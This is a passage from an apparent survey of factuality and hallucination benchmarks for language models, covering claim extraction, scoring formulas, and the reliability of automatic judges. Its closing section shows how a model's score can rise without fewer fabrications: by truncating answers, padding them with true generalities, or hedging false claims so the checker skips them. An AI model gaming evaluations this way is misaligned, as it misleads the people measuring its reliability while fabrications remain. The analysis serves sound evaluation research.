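Such detail is expensive, and automatic judges reproduce it poorly. Niu and colleagues measured detection with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. GPT-4 Turbo scored 63.4 at deciding whether a response contained a hallucination but only 28.3 at locating it. A Llama 2 13B model they fine-tuned on the annotations scored 78.7 and 52.7 on the same two tasks.

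*CORTEX* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, describes *RAGTruth* as apparently the only public benchmark for retrieval-based answers with human annotation fine enough to score a detector token by token. The original responses come from 2023 models, but other researchers have since annotated responses from the newer Llama 3 8B, which *LUMINA* (2025) uses to extend the test set. Some later work uses less of the annotation's detail. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, treats a response as hallucinated if it contains any marked span, which discards the type and severity of the errors.

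Niu and colleagues also tested whether their fine-tuned detector could reduce hallucinations. For each of 450 tasks, they took one response from Llama 2 7B and one from Mistral 7B. When they chose between the two at random, 52.4% of the chosen responses contained a hallucination according to the human annotations. Choosing the response with fewer spans that the detector flagged lowered this to 41.1%. Accepting only responses with no flagged spans lowered it to 19.3%, but left 122 tasks without a response.

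Those percentages imply that both rules produced about 265 responses without a hallucination. The strict rule did better by withholding bad responses, without adding any good ones. Under Vectara's method, which leaves out refusals, the hallucination rate would fall by half. If each withheld response counted as a failure, as an ineligible one does in FACTS Grounding, the score would stay the same. The user would still receive about 120 fewer responses with hallucinations.

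## How are long answers scored when no source is supplied?

When a user asks for a biography or an explanation without supplying a document, the scorer has to find its own evidence. Since 2023, most methods have split the answer into claims and checked each one. The score depends heavily on how the method splits the answer and how much detail it requires.

### Biographies checked against Wikipedia

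Min and colleagues first applied their method, FActScore, only to biographies. They picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, covering a range of nationalities, professions and levels of fame, and prompted each model with "Tell me a bio of" and the person's name. Biographies suit the method because most of their statements are specific and objective, and Wikipedia covers their subjects reasonably well.

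A language model split each biography into claims, and human annotators corrected the list. Other annotators then marked each claim as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the prompt. Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which a language model decides whether Wikipedia passages retrieved for each claim support it.

A model's FActScore is the average factual precision of its answers, excluding refusals. A ten-claim biography has the same weight in the average as a sixty-claim one. Every claim within a biography also has the same weight, so a wrong nationality lowers the score as much as a wrong year for a minor award. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, uses the same formula.

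FActScore appears to count irrelevant claims as failures, judging by the published percentages. This mattered most for PerplexityAI, which often copied search results that had little to do with the person it was asked about. Excluding irrelevant claims would raise its score from 71.5% to about 85%, and ChatGPT's from 58% to about 65%.

The published formula has no penalty for short answers, so two models can score about the same even if one makes far more claims. Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two small open models from 2023, both had a precision of about 40%, but Alpaca made about 17 claims per biography and Vicuna about 46. Alpaca's biographies therefore contained roughly 7 supported and 10 unsupported claims, and Vicuna's roughly 18 and 27. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims and the share of refusals alongside the score.

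### From biographies to any topic

In 2024, Wei and colleagues released LongFact, a broader set of prompts, and SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a method for scoring the answers. LongFact has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics (Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, *FactBench*, 2024). People chose the topics and GPT-4 wrote the prompts, each about a concept or an object within a topic. One prompt asks for an overview of the International Monetary Fund. Later work, such as *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024), often uses only a subset of 250 prompts about objects.

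SAFE looks for evidence with Google Search, which covers far more topics than Wikipedia. Suppose someone asks who Marta Ellingsen, the invented botanist, was, and a model responds:

"Marta Ellingsen was a Norwegian botanist who published a flora of Svalbard in 1938. It is a delight to read and won her the Linnean Medal."

SAFE first has a language model split each sentence of the answer into claims. The first sentence gives five claims: she was Norwegian, she was a botanist, she published a flora, the flora covers Svalbard, and it came out in 1938. The second gives two, "It is a delight to read" and "It won her the Linnean Medal".

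Nobody could check those last two claims on their own, because "it" could refer to anything. The model therefore rewrites each claim to be self-contained, for example as "Marta Ellingsen's flora of Svalbard won her the Linnean Medal".

A relevance check then removes claims that have no bearing on the question. All seven claims stay because they are about Ellingsen or her book. If the response had added that polar bears live on Svalbard, this step should have removed that claim, whereas FActScore would have counted it as a failure.

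Finally, SAFE searches for evidence on each claim, and the model compares the results with the claim. Suppose the results confirm all five claims from the first sentence but contain nothing about a medal or whether the book is enjoyable. If the model judges these claims correctly, S is 5, U is 2, and factual precision is 71%. The opinion about the book lowers precision as much as the medal claim does, although only the medal could be a fabrication.

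### How much detail is enough?

Wei and colleagues also changed the scoring formula so that a very short answer could no longer get full marks. Ideally, a score would include recall, the share of all the relevant facts that the answer contains. Without a complete list of those facts, they settled on a fixed number, K, of supported claims that counts as enough. The formulas are:

- precision: P = S/(S+U)
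- recall at K: R = min(S/K, 1)
- F1@K = 2PR/(P+R), or 0 if S is 0

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. The Ellingsen response has a recall of 0.5 and an F1@K of 0.59 when K is 10, and a recall of 1 and an F1@K of 0.83 when K is 5.

The choice of K can decide which of two answers wins. In this invented example, the short answer has 10 supported claims and no unsupported ones, while the long answer has 40 supported and 10 unsupported:

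| K | F1@K of the short answer | F1@K of the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 80 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

K also determines when adding a doubtful claim raises the expected score. Until S reaches K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(K+S+U), and an extra claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. At a score of 0.6, for example, even a claim with a 35% chance of being supported helps on average. Once S has reached K, only precision matters, so an extra claim helps on average only if it is more likely to be supported than the answer's average claim. The higher K is, therefore, the more the score favours detail over caution, even if the detail brings more errors.

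Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *FaStfact* that K is commonly set to the median or maximum number of claims that the software extracts from a sample of models' answers. They object that this is circular, since K then depends on the extractor and on the models in the sample. This K reflects how much models usually write, which may not be how much a reader needs.

### Only the claims that can be checked

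In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) argue that FActScore and SAFE wrongly treat everything in an answer as checkable. This assumption works fairly well for biographies, but other answers mix facts with advice, opinions and hypothetical examples. SAFE extracted "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV" as claims from the texts they tested. Searching for evidence on such claims is pointless, and counting them as unsupported unfairly lowers the model's score.

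VeriScore therefore extracts only verifiable claims. Each claim should describe a single event or state, with any details, such as time and place, that a reader needs to identify it. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster variant, uses the same definition. VeriScore's extractor reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace "it" with the name of the book as it extracts the claim. In the Ellingsen response, it should skip "It is a delight to read" and keep the claim about the medal.

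Three annotators compared the claims that SAFE and VeriScore extracted from the same texts, and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgments. The comparison left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money, which may have made SAFE look somewhat worse than it is. But VeriScore does distinguish between kinds of text, finding about two verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's biographies and 0.03 in its short stories.

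Each claim then serves as a Google query, and a language model reads the titles and snippets of up to ten results. A claim passes only if the results support every part of it. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims this way and found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. VeriScore counts the last two groups as unsupported, so the search results were inconclusive for about 94% of the unsupported claims in that sample. A fall in U could mean that a model fabricates less, or that it makes more claims that are easy to confirm from a snippet.

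Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims extracted from all the tested models' answers in a given domain. This gave a K of 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies, and 11 for ordinary ChatGPT conversations shared by users. A lower K makes sense for casual conversations, which call for less detail than an encyclopaedic overview, but this method also makes a model's score depend on which other models are tested. For example, an answer with 21 supported and 4 unsupported claims has an F1@K of 0.91 when K is 21. If the testers add models that make more claims and K rises to 30, the same answer scores 0.76.

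Longer answers also do better under this formula. One 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote about 16 sentences per answer and had an average VeriScore of 56.0, while another wrote about 9 and averaged 43.5. Song and colleagues attribute the lower score to the effect of shorter answers on recall. They consider it debatable whether longer answers should always be preferred.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) objects that this kind of recall can exceed 1 and that K is "semi-arbitrary". The first objection applies only to the plain ratio S/K, since VeriScore's published formula caps recall at 1. But with that cap and K at 32, an answer with 200 supported claims gets no more credit for detail than one with 32. The second objection is harder to answer. The paper leaves K out and reports factual precision and the number of supported claims separately, which makes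 it easier to see which of the two has changed.

Researchers still use VeriScore, but not always with the same K. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs it with GPT-5, defines K as the median number of supported claims instead of extracted ones. If the median answer has 32 claims, of which 24 are supported, its F1@K is 0.75 when K is 32 and 0.86 when K is 24. Two papers can therefore report different VeriScores for the same answers and verdicts.

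### The same answer, split differently

How a method splits an answer into claims can also change the score, even when the evidence is the same. SAFE split the Ellingsen response into seven claims. VeriScore might extract only three: she was a Norwegian botanist, she published a flora of Svalbard in 1938, and the flora won her the Linnean Medal.

A poor extractor might instead keep SAFE's seven claims and add three that overlap with them: "Ellingsen was a Norwegian botanist", "Ellingsen published a flora of Svalbard" and "Ellingsen published a flora of Svalbard in 1938". Song and colleagues found that SAFE did this with a text about Longwood House, extracting the claims that the house is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world.

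| How the response is split | S | U | Factual precision | F1@K with K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three whole events or states | 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.50 |
| Seven separate details | 5 | 2 | 71% | 0.83 |
| Ten overlapping claims | 8 | 2 | 80% | 0.89 |

The response contains one possible fabrication, the medal, in every row. If K were the median number of extracted claims, K would be lower for a method that extracts fewer claims, so some of the difference in F1@K would disappear, but the difference in precision would remain.

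Splitting matters even more when one detail is wrong. If the flora had really come out in 1936, precision would be 57% with seven details but 33% with three larger claims, because the wrong year would make the whole claim about the flora count as wrong.

Smaller claims aren't always better, because splitting a sentence can remove the part that needs checking. Song and colleagues give the example of an answer that says a 1968 karate championship solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker can confirm that he won and that he has this reputation without confirming that the win solidified it.

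*VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such losses occur. Annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE had extracted and found 12.7% of them incomplete, half of these because a condition was missing. For example, one answer predicted that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if people no longer wanted it for jewelry, but SAFE extracted the fall in price without the condition. The extracted claims also missed an average of 1.2 links per answer, such as one event causing or preceding another.

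VeriFact uses three language models to look for incomplete and missing claims, then rewrites or adds claims before checking them. On a test set chosen to be difficult, 22.5% of its claims were incomplete, compared with 56.7% of SAFE's and 70.4% of FActScore's. When people repaired incomplete claims by hand, 24.9% changed verdict. Far fewer claims were then supported and more were contradicted, so incomplete claims tend to make an answer look more accurate than it is. The overall effect may be modest, since if a quarter of the 12.7% of claims that are incomplete in ordinary answers changed verdict, that would be about 3% of all claims.

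Wan and colleagues found many more faults when they inspected the claims SAFE extracted from a single answer about kinds of knowledge. They judged 39 of the 57 claims faulty, mostly for being too vague to check or repeating one another. For example, SAFE extracted one claim that a priori knowledge is justified using reason and a later one that it is based on pure reason. An answer can therefore earn credit for the same fact three times if it introduces a point, develops it and then sums it up.

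Extraction and checking are also slow and expensive. When Song and colleagues ran VeriScore on OpenAI's models, scoring 400 GPT-4o answers cost over $1,000, or about $2.60 per answer. That isn't far below the $4 Min and colleagues paid people to check a biography. Song and colleagues then trained smaller open models to do the same work for much less.

FaStfact, the method of Wan and colleagues, uses fewer tokens by extracting claims from several sentences at once, or even from the whole answer, which also makes repetition easier to spot. The extractor rates each claim without looking anything up, and FaStfact searches the web only when the extractor's confidence is low. For those claims it reads whole web pages, which average about 7,000 words, while earlier methods used snippets of about 24 words. It needed about 5,600 tokens per answer, compared with 22,800 for VeriScore and 49,600 for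 SAFE. However, a widespread misconception could pass unchecked if the extractor rates it as true with high confidence.

To compare the methods, Wan and colleagues assembled FaStfact-Bench, a set of 400 long answers with human annotations, which *ElementCheck* (2026) has since used. They ran five methods on it with the same underlying model and computed scores with their version of F1@K. The answers got 0.79 from the human annotations, 0.78 from FaStfact, 0.90 from VeriScore, 0.96 from SAFE, and 0.92 and 0.99 from the other two methods.

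FaStfact's average score is close to the human score partly by luck. It scored biographies 0.16 too high and open-ended writing tasks 0.11 too low, and these errors largely cancelled out. A developer who used it only on biographies would get a much less accurate result.

### Harder prompts

A better scoring formula does little to distinguish models if nearly all of them do well on the prompts. Bayat and colleagues built FactBench from real conversations with chatbots, which include requests for travel itineraries, recipes and medical information. They started with about 294,000 distinct prompts and used language models to find those that were useful and had checkable answers. They then kept 1,000 that chatbots had answered especially unreliably.

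Their checker labels each claim supported, unsupported, or, when the evidence isn't clear enough, undecidable. To select the prompts, they gave each response a hallucination score, which is the number of unsupported claims plus half the number of undecidable ones, divided by the square root of the number of verifiable claims. If a third of a response's claims are unsupported and none are undecidable, the score is 3/3, or 1, with 9 claims and 12/6, or 2, with 36. The square root prevents the many correct claims in a long response from masking its errors, but it also makes prompts that lead to long responses more likely to be selected.

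The selected prompts fall into three tiers by the strength of the chatbots that originally answered them. The hardest tier has 532 prompts, answered by models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, which were strong when the conversations were collected.

Language models wrote the LongFact prompts and filtered those in FactBench, so some of the prompts are flawed. *FACTORY* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) points to a LongFact prompt about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which was signed in 1494, before the country existed. Another is about who Emilia Chico is, although she isn't well known. In FactBench's hardest tier, 16% of the prompts contain words such as "best" or "top", which suggests that they call for an opinion. Even a model with good knowledge can get a low score on such prompts, because nobody could find evidence for any answer.

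For FACTORY, language models wrote prompts from Wikipedia topics, and the researchers kept those on which two Llama models had a factual precision below 60%. Human annotators then spent about five minutes on each prompt and edited or rejected those that were ambiguous, hypothetical, unanswerable or likely to have a different answer next year. This left 10,156 prompts. One asks about Benni McCarthy's difficulties in his first seasons as head coach of Cape Town City FC, and how the team did in league and cup competitions.

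People checked samples of sentences from six leading models of early 2025, which had been given relevant passages to consult. For most of the models, precision was over 90% on LongFact, about 85% on FactBench's hardest tier, and about 75% on FACTORY. On a hard subset of 421 FACTORY prompts, it was about 60%. These models have since been replaced, but the comparison shows how much the choice of prompts can affect a score.

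Some of the hard subset's difficulty comes from how Chen, Li and colleagues selected it. They chose it from prompts on which Claude and GPT models had a precision of around 50%, then tested models from those families on it. The result shows that such prompts exist, but it is little evidence of how often users would meet such errors. Comparing the Claude and GPT models with others that were not used in the selection may also be unfair.

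However, the low scores seem to reflect missing knowledge. When the team replaced 100 of the hard prompts with simple questions about the people and things those prompts mentioned, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better but still made more errors than on earlier benchmarks.

Results also depend on the test conditions. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used VeriScore to test a version of DeepSeek V3, which was also among the six models, apparently without giving it passages to consult. Its precision was only 22% on the hard FACTORY prompts and 75% on LongFact. The lack of passages may explain much of these low scores, but so may the automatic judge, since VeriScore counts a claim as unsupported when the search snippets are inconclusive.

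### Counting what an answer leaves out

Harder prompts can reveal more errors, but factual precision still does not measure omissions. F1@K accounts for omissions only crudely, because it uses the same K for every prompt in a set, even though a broad question about the International Monetary Fund needs far more facts than a narrow one about a single event.

Wan and colleagues give each answer its own target, K′, the number of claims that human annotators think an extractor should find in it. Their formula for recall is 2/(1+e^(γ|S−K′|)), where γ sets how steeply the score falls. Recall is 1 when S equals K′ and drops if S is lower or higher. This penalises an extractor that repeats claims and stops extra claims from raising the score without limit. But it doesn't detect omissions, because K′ comes from the answer itself, so a one-line biography with no errors can get full marks.

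FactRBench, which Liu and colleagues released with VeriFact, compares each answer with a list of reference facts. It has 1,096 prompts. For the 649 that come from FactBench, the team collected answers from four language models and kept the facts that VeriFact marked as supported, about 71 per prompt. The other 447 are questions from Reddit forums such as r/askscience, and their reference facts come from highly rated human answers. Recall is the share of the reference facts that appear in a model's answer.

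One of the questions asks why English isn't the official language of the United States. Llama 3.1 70B answered in one long sentence that the country had no official language at federal level. The answer had a precision of 100% but didn't give a reason. Its recall was 34%, since the reference facts include explanations such as concern about discrimination.

Recall depends heavily on where the reference facts come from. GPT-4o had a recall of 77% on the FactBench prompts and only 17% on the Reddit questions, while its precision was over 80% on both. It had an advantage on the FactBench prompts because its own answers helped supply the reference facts. On the Reddit questions, the reference facts combine what several people chose to mention, and a good answer needn't repeat all of it. FactRBench can show that one model covers more of the reference facts than another, but a recall of 17% doesn't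 mean an answer left out 83% of what the user needed.

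## How far can the automatic judges be trusted?

All these scores depend on an automatic judge, which makes mistakes. Researchers measure these mistakes by having people label a sample of answers as good or bad, then comparing the judge's verdicts with the labels. This gives the share of bad answers that the judge catches, s, and the share of good answers that it wrongly flags, f. A perfect judge would have an s of 100% and an f of 0%. If a judge flagged answers at random, s and f would be equal, however many it flagged.

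### The judges in FACTS Grounding

Jacovi and colleagues tested the version 1 judges on 402 responses that people had labelled as grounded or ungrounded in the supplied document. They tried seven sets of instructions with each judge and kept the best, but the judges still passed between 32% and 56% of the ungrounded responses.

Overall, the judges were right 81% to 87% of the time. But roughly 85% of the responses were grounded, so a judge that passed every response would have done about as well. Jacovi and colleagues therefore chose the instructions by macro-F1, which gives the grounded and ungrounded classes equal weight.

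Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for grounded responses and one for ungrounded ones. The F1 for ungrounded responses is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of responses failed by the judge that really were ungrounded) and recall (the share of ungrounded responses that the judge failed). The F1 for grounded responses is calculated the same way from the responses that the judge passed. A judge that passed everything would get about 92 for grounded responses and 0 for ungrounded ones, so its macro-F1 would be 46. GPT-4o got 88 and 52, which gives a macro-F1 of 70. The 52 is low partly because nearly 60 of the 100 or so responses that GPT-4o failed were in fact grounded.

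For version 2, Cheng and colleagues tested judges on another 320 labelled responses. The two they chose, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, both had a macro-F1 of about 65. They also tested the old judges on the new set. The values of s and f below for that set follow from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Test set | Ungrounded responses caught (s) | Grounded responses wrongly failed (f) | Macro-F1 |
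|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | version 1 | 44% | 5% | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | version 1 | 55% | 11% | 70 |
| GPT-4o | version 1 | 68% | 17% | 70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old instructions | version 2 | 15% | 1% | 57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, old instructions | version 2 | 28% | 21% | 53 |
| GPT-4o, old instructions | version 2 | 29% | 12% | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new instructions | version 2 | 49% | 17% | 65 |
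| GPT-5, new instructions | version 2 | 68% | 27% | 65 |

The old judges did much worse on the new test set, missing 71% to 85% of the ungrounded responses. The errors in the newer responses may have been harder to spot. The original figures were probably also somewhat too favorable, because Jacovi and colleagues used the same responses to choose the best of seven sets of instructions and to report the results. Only about 60 of those responses were ungrounded, so each value of s has a margin of error of around 12 points.

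The new instructions made GPT-5 stricter, but of the 78 extra responses that it failed, only 27 were ungrounded. The other 51 were grounded and should have passed.

The judges for the eligibility check, which is meant to reject evasive responses, are weaker still. On 450 labelled responses, their macro-F1 ranged from 55 to 61. Each judge misclassified between 63% and 81% of the "positive" class and between 5% and 16% of the "negative" class, but Jacovi and colleagues don't say clearly whether positive means eligible or ineligible. If it means eligible, all three judges must have agreed in rejecting at least 17% of the eligible responses. That is hard to reconcile with the leaderboard, where the check lowered scores by at most 5%.

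"Positive" therefore probably means ineligible. If so, GPT-4o caught only 19% of the ineligible responses. A response is disqualified only if all three judges agree, so the full check can't have caught more than 19%. The small drop in leaderboard scores is then poor evidence that models rarely evade a request.

In version 1, the judges favoured their own responses by 3.23 points on average, but this preference varied. On the public prompts, before the eligibility check, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked its own responses first among the nine models, while the other two judges ranked them fourth. On the private prompts, it too ranked them fourth. Averaging across judges from different companies reduces the bias. If only one of three judges favours a model by three points, the model's average rises by one point.

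### Hard summaries, and a judge with examples

FaithBench tests judges on summaries that are difficult to assess. Bao and colleagues used three labels. "Benign" marks harmless additions. "Unwanted" marks content that contradicts the article, or that is neither in the article nor true. "Questionable" marks cases where people may reasonably disagree about whether there is a hallucination.

In the first edition, which had 660 summaries, none of the 12 detectors did much better than chance. Bao and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of s and 1 − f, so random flagging scores 50%. GPT-4 Turbo did best with 57.7%, HHEM-2.1 got 55.7%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than chance with 44.9%.

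These detectors would do better on ordinary summaries, because the articles in FaithBench were chosen based on disagreement among detectors, including some of these. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* also tested detectors on easier material. GPT-4o, with the FACTS Grounding instructions, had a balanced accuracy of 82.6% on the news summaries from RAGTruth and 65.9% on FaithBench. HHEM-2.1-Open got 64.4% and 52.6%.

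FaithJudge, the method introduced in the same paper, gives the judge annotated examples. FaithBench has summaries of each article from ten models, so the judge can read nine of them with their human annotations before it assesses the tenth. The best judge was OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting. It caught 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones, so s was 81% and f was 13%. Its balanced accuracy was 84.0%, compared with at most 68.8% for language models without examples.

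That figure leaves out the benign and questionable cases. FaithJudge passed 50 of the 84 summaries labelled benign, which is reasonable if benign additions are acceptable but wrong under Vectara's rule against outside knowledge. In a slightly smaller test that counted benign and questionable cases as hallucinations, the balanced accuracy fell to 77.6%.

A poster on FaithJudge includes Grok 3's summary of a news report about an explosion at a chemical plant. The summary calls the chemical carcinogenic, where the report calls it "reportedly carcinogenic", and it changes "no reports of casualties" from an earlier explosion to "no casualties". FaithJudge flagged both changes. Such small differences are easy to miss, and people may disagree about whether they matter.

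The examples also limit where FaithJudge can be used. Anyone using it on new articles would first have to pay people to annotate several summaries of each one, so it couldn't simply replace HHEM on Vectara's private set of 7,700 articles.

### Long documents and unreliable labels

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on much longer texts. Their benchmark, TRIVIA+, has 3,224 examples, each with a question, a reference text and an answer from one of three models. The reference texts average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000.

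People also find such texts hard to judge. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was right only about 77% of the time, while labels on which two annotators agreed were right 89% of the time. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues therefore collected up to six labels per sentence and later removed the least reliable annotators. The specialists who labelled FaithBench sometimes agreed no more than chance would predict before they discussed their labels. After discussion, their agreement on telling unwanted hallucinations from consistent summaries reached 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of a judge's apparent errors may therefore be errors in the human labels.

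On TRIVIA+, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the right verdict on 74.9% of the answers. It caught 82% of the hallucinated ones, but 40% of its flags were false alarms, which implies that it flagged about 29% of the faithful answers. Its F1 for hallucinated answers fell from 0.71 with texts under 1,000 characters to 0.62 with texts over 5,000. The F1 of a smaller model that the team fine-tuned as a detector fell further, from 0.73 to 0.50.

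The choice of test can make a detector look far better than this. In HaluEval, an older benchmark, the errors come from a model that was told to answer incorrectly. The fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 0.996 on those errors, but only 0.66 to 0.67 on errors that models made naturally.

Testing a judge against labels from a language model is even more misleading. When Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues did this, a judge with a few examples in its prompt seemed to be right 93.0% of the time, but it was right only 73.8% of the time against human labels. The model's labels apparently came from the same judge without the examples, so the two versions shared many mistakes. If developers train a model with one language model as the judge and then evaluate it with a similar one, agreement between the two judges doesn't show that the answers improved.

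### Checking one claim at a time

Judges do better when they check short claims instead of whole answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) tested a language model as a judge on 500 separate facts. The model's verdicts were right for 92% of the facts in short answers and 94% of those in long ones.

Measured agreement between automatic judges and people depends on who supplies the human labels. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared the labels of three recent models with those of two annotators, who each labelled a different set of about 100 claims. The models agreed with the first annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and with the second on 80% to 90%. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims as unsupported that the second annotator had accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. Grok 4.1 Fast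 was more lenient. It accepted 14 claims that the second annotator had marked as unsupported, and flagged 6 that the annotator had accepted.

Leniency was also the main problem in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), where 15 researchers checked 80 claims against the sources cited for them. In 85% of the disagreements, the language model had rated a claim as fully supported and the researcher hadn't. Some of the claims were unclear, and those from Elicit, a research assistant, often confused the researchers. With Elicit's claims excluded, the model and the researchers agreed 75% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported.

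Search results can lead an automatic judge to reject a true claim or accept a false one. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that SAFE, the Google-based method for long answers, agreed with human labels less often than BAFE, the paper's own checker. In one example, SAFE rejected a correct claim because the search snippets didn't make the relevant fact clear. In another, it wrongly accepted that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations because the snippets were repetitive and misleading. BAFE gave the right verdict both times, running one search per claim compared with SAFE's five.

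Under an all-or-nothing rule, a judge's false alarms add up with length just as real errors do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of supported claims, each independently, it will fail about 10% of entirely correct answers with 10 claims and 18% of those with 20. A model that wrote answers half as long would therefore get fewer false alarms, even if all its claims were true at either length.

### What the errors do to a hallucination rate

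Suppose a share t of a model's answers are bad, and the judge flags a share s of the bad answers and a share f of the good ones. The observed hallucination rate is then t·s + (1 − t)·f, where t·s is the share of all answers flagged correctly and (1 − t)·f is the share flagged wrongly.

On their own test set, the version 1 judges in FACTS Grounding caught an average of 55% of ungrounded responses (s = 0.55) and wrongly flagged an average of 11% of grounded ones (f = 0.11). If 10% of a model's responses were ungrounded, the judges would correctly flag 5.5% of all responses and wrongly flag 9.9%, for an observed rate of 15.4%. If training then halved the true rate to 5%, they would correctly flag 2.75% and wrongly flag 10.45%, so the observed rate would fall by only a seventh, to 13.2%.

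The table repeats the calculation for other judges:

| Judge | s | f | Observed rate when t is 10% | Observed rate when t is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding version 1 judges, first test set | 0.55 | 0.11 | 15.4% | 13.2% |
| The same judges, second test set | 0.24 | 0.11 | 12.3% | 11.7% |
| FACTS Grounding version 2 judges | 0.58 | 0.22 | 25.6% | 23.8% |
| FaithJudge on FaithBench | 0.81 | 0.13 | 19.8% | 16.4% |
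| Claude 3.5 Sonnet on TRIVIA+ | 0.82 | 0.29 | 34.3% | 31.7% |

The formula can also be written as f + t·(s − f), so when the true rate changes by one point, the observed rate changes by only s − f points, which is 0.44 for the version 1 judges. The factor s − f equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. The observed rate therefore changes by 68% of the real change with FaithJudge, and would change by about 15% of it with GPT-4 Turbo on FaithBench.

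A change of style can produce the same fall without any real gain. If the true rate stayed at 10% but f dropped from 11% to 8.6%, the observed rate would still fall from 15.4% to 13.2%. Shorter answers could lower f, as could sentences copied from the document, which are easy for a judge to match. The observed rate would also fall to 13.2% if the model's errors became harder for the judge to detect and s dropped from 55% to 33%, but users would get just as many bad answers.

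Anyone who knows s and f can reverse the formula to estimate the true rate as (observed rate − f)/(s − f). But a small error in f can change the estimate a lot. If the observed rate is 13.2%, the estimated true rate is 5% when f is 11%, but only about 0.5% when f is 13%.

Some benchmarks are easier than the labelled test sets, so the share of faithful summaries that a judge wrongly flags (f) is sometimes lower on them. As long as the share of bad summaries it catches (s) is greater than f, the observed rate can't be lower than f. The best model on Vectara's old leaderboard had an observed rate of 0.6%, so HHEM can't have wrongly flagged more than about 0.6% of that model's faithful summaries. The model's true error rate could still have been higher than 0.6%. If HHEM caught only 30% of the bad summaries, up to 2% of all the model's summaries could have been bad.

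### Do the rankings survive?

A defender of these benchmarks can reply that comparing models matters more than knowing their exact rates. If s and f are the same for every model, and s is greater than f, the model with the higher true rate also has the higher observed rate. The observed gaps between models are smaller than the true ones, so a benchmark needs more prompts to detect them.

Judges can disagree on how many responses pass but still agree on how some models rank. In version 1 of FACTS Grounding, GPT-4o's pass rate for each model's public responses was 9 to 21 percentage points lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro's. Yet both judges ranked Gemini 1.5 Flash first and OpenAI's two o1 models last. In a test of FaithJudge with three different judges, the judges flagged between 29 and 94 of o3-mini's 511 responses. All three, one of which was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, ranked Llama 4 Maverick behind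 o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

HHEM's rankings are less reassuring. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* compared rankings of ten models and found that Vectara's HHEM leaderboard ordered 16 of the 45 pairs of models differently from the human labels, while FaithJudge reversed only 6. Random rankings would reverse about 22 on average. However, the leaderboard positions and human labels that Bao and colleagues published in 2024 also differ on just 6 pairs, counting all three kinds of hallucination. HHEM's agreement with human labels may therefore depend on its version and on the set of summaries.

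The reply is weakest for comparisons of a model before and after factuality training. It requires s and f to stay constant, but training can change the length, wording and specificity of answers, which can change both s and f. The gains from training may also be small compared with the effect of the judge. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five training methods under the same conditions and found that changing the judge, the source of evidence or the value of K each affected the results more than any of the methods did.

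Researchers could check whether f changes by having people label answers from both the original and the tuned model, then calculating f for each. But to tell an f of 11% from one of 8.6%, they would need more than 1,000 good answers from each model. The two FACTS Grounding test sets contained only about 340 and 250.

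## How can a score improve without fewer fabrications?

Even if a judge never made a mistake, a score could rise while every fabrication stayed in the answer. For example, a longer biography of Marta Ellingsen, the invented botanist, might contain 14 supported claims and 6 unsupported ones, all six of them fabrications. After training, the model might change this biography in one of four ways.

It might correct four of the false claims, for example by giving her birth year as 1904 instead of 1902. It might cut the text to the five claims most likely to be true. It might keep everything and add 20 true generalities, such as that Bergen is a city in Norway. Or it might hedge four of the false claims, writing "she may have won the Linnean Medal", so that the extractor skips them because they no longer assert anything definite.

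| Version | S | U | False claims in the text | Factual precision | F1@20 | All-or-nothing verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 6 | 6 | 70% | 0.70 | fail |
| Four false claims corrected | 18 | 2 | 2 | 90% | 0.90 | fail |
| Cut to five safe claims | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.40 | pass |
| 20 true generalities added | 34 | 6 | 6 | 85% | 0.92 | fail |
| Four false claims hedged | 14 | 2 | 6 (4 hedged) | 88% | 0.78 | fail |

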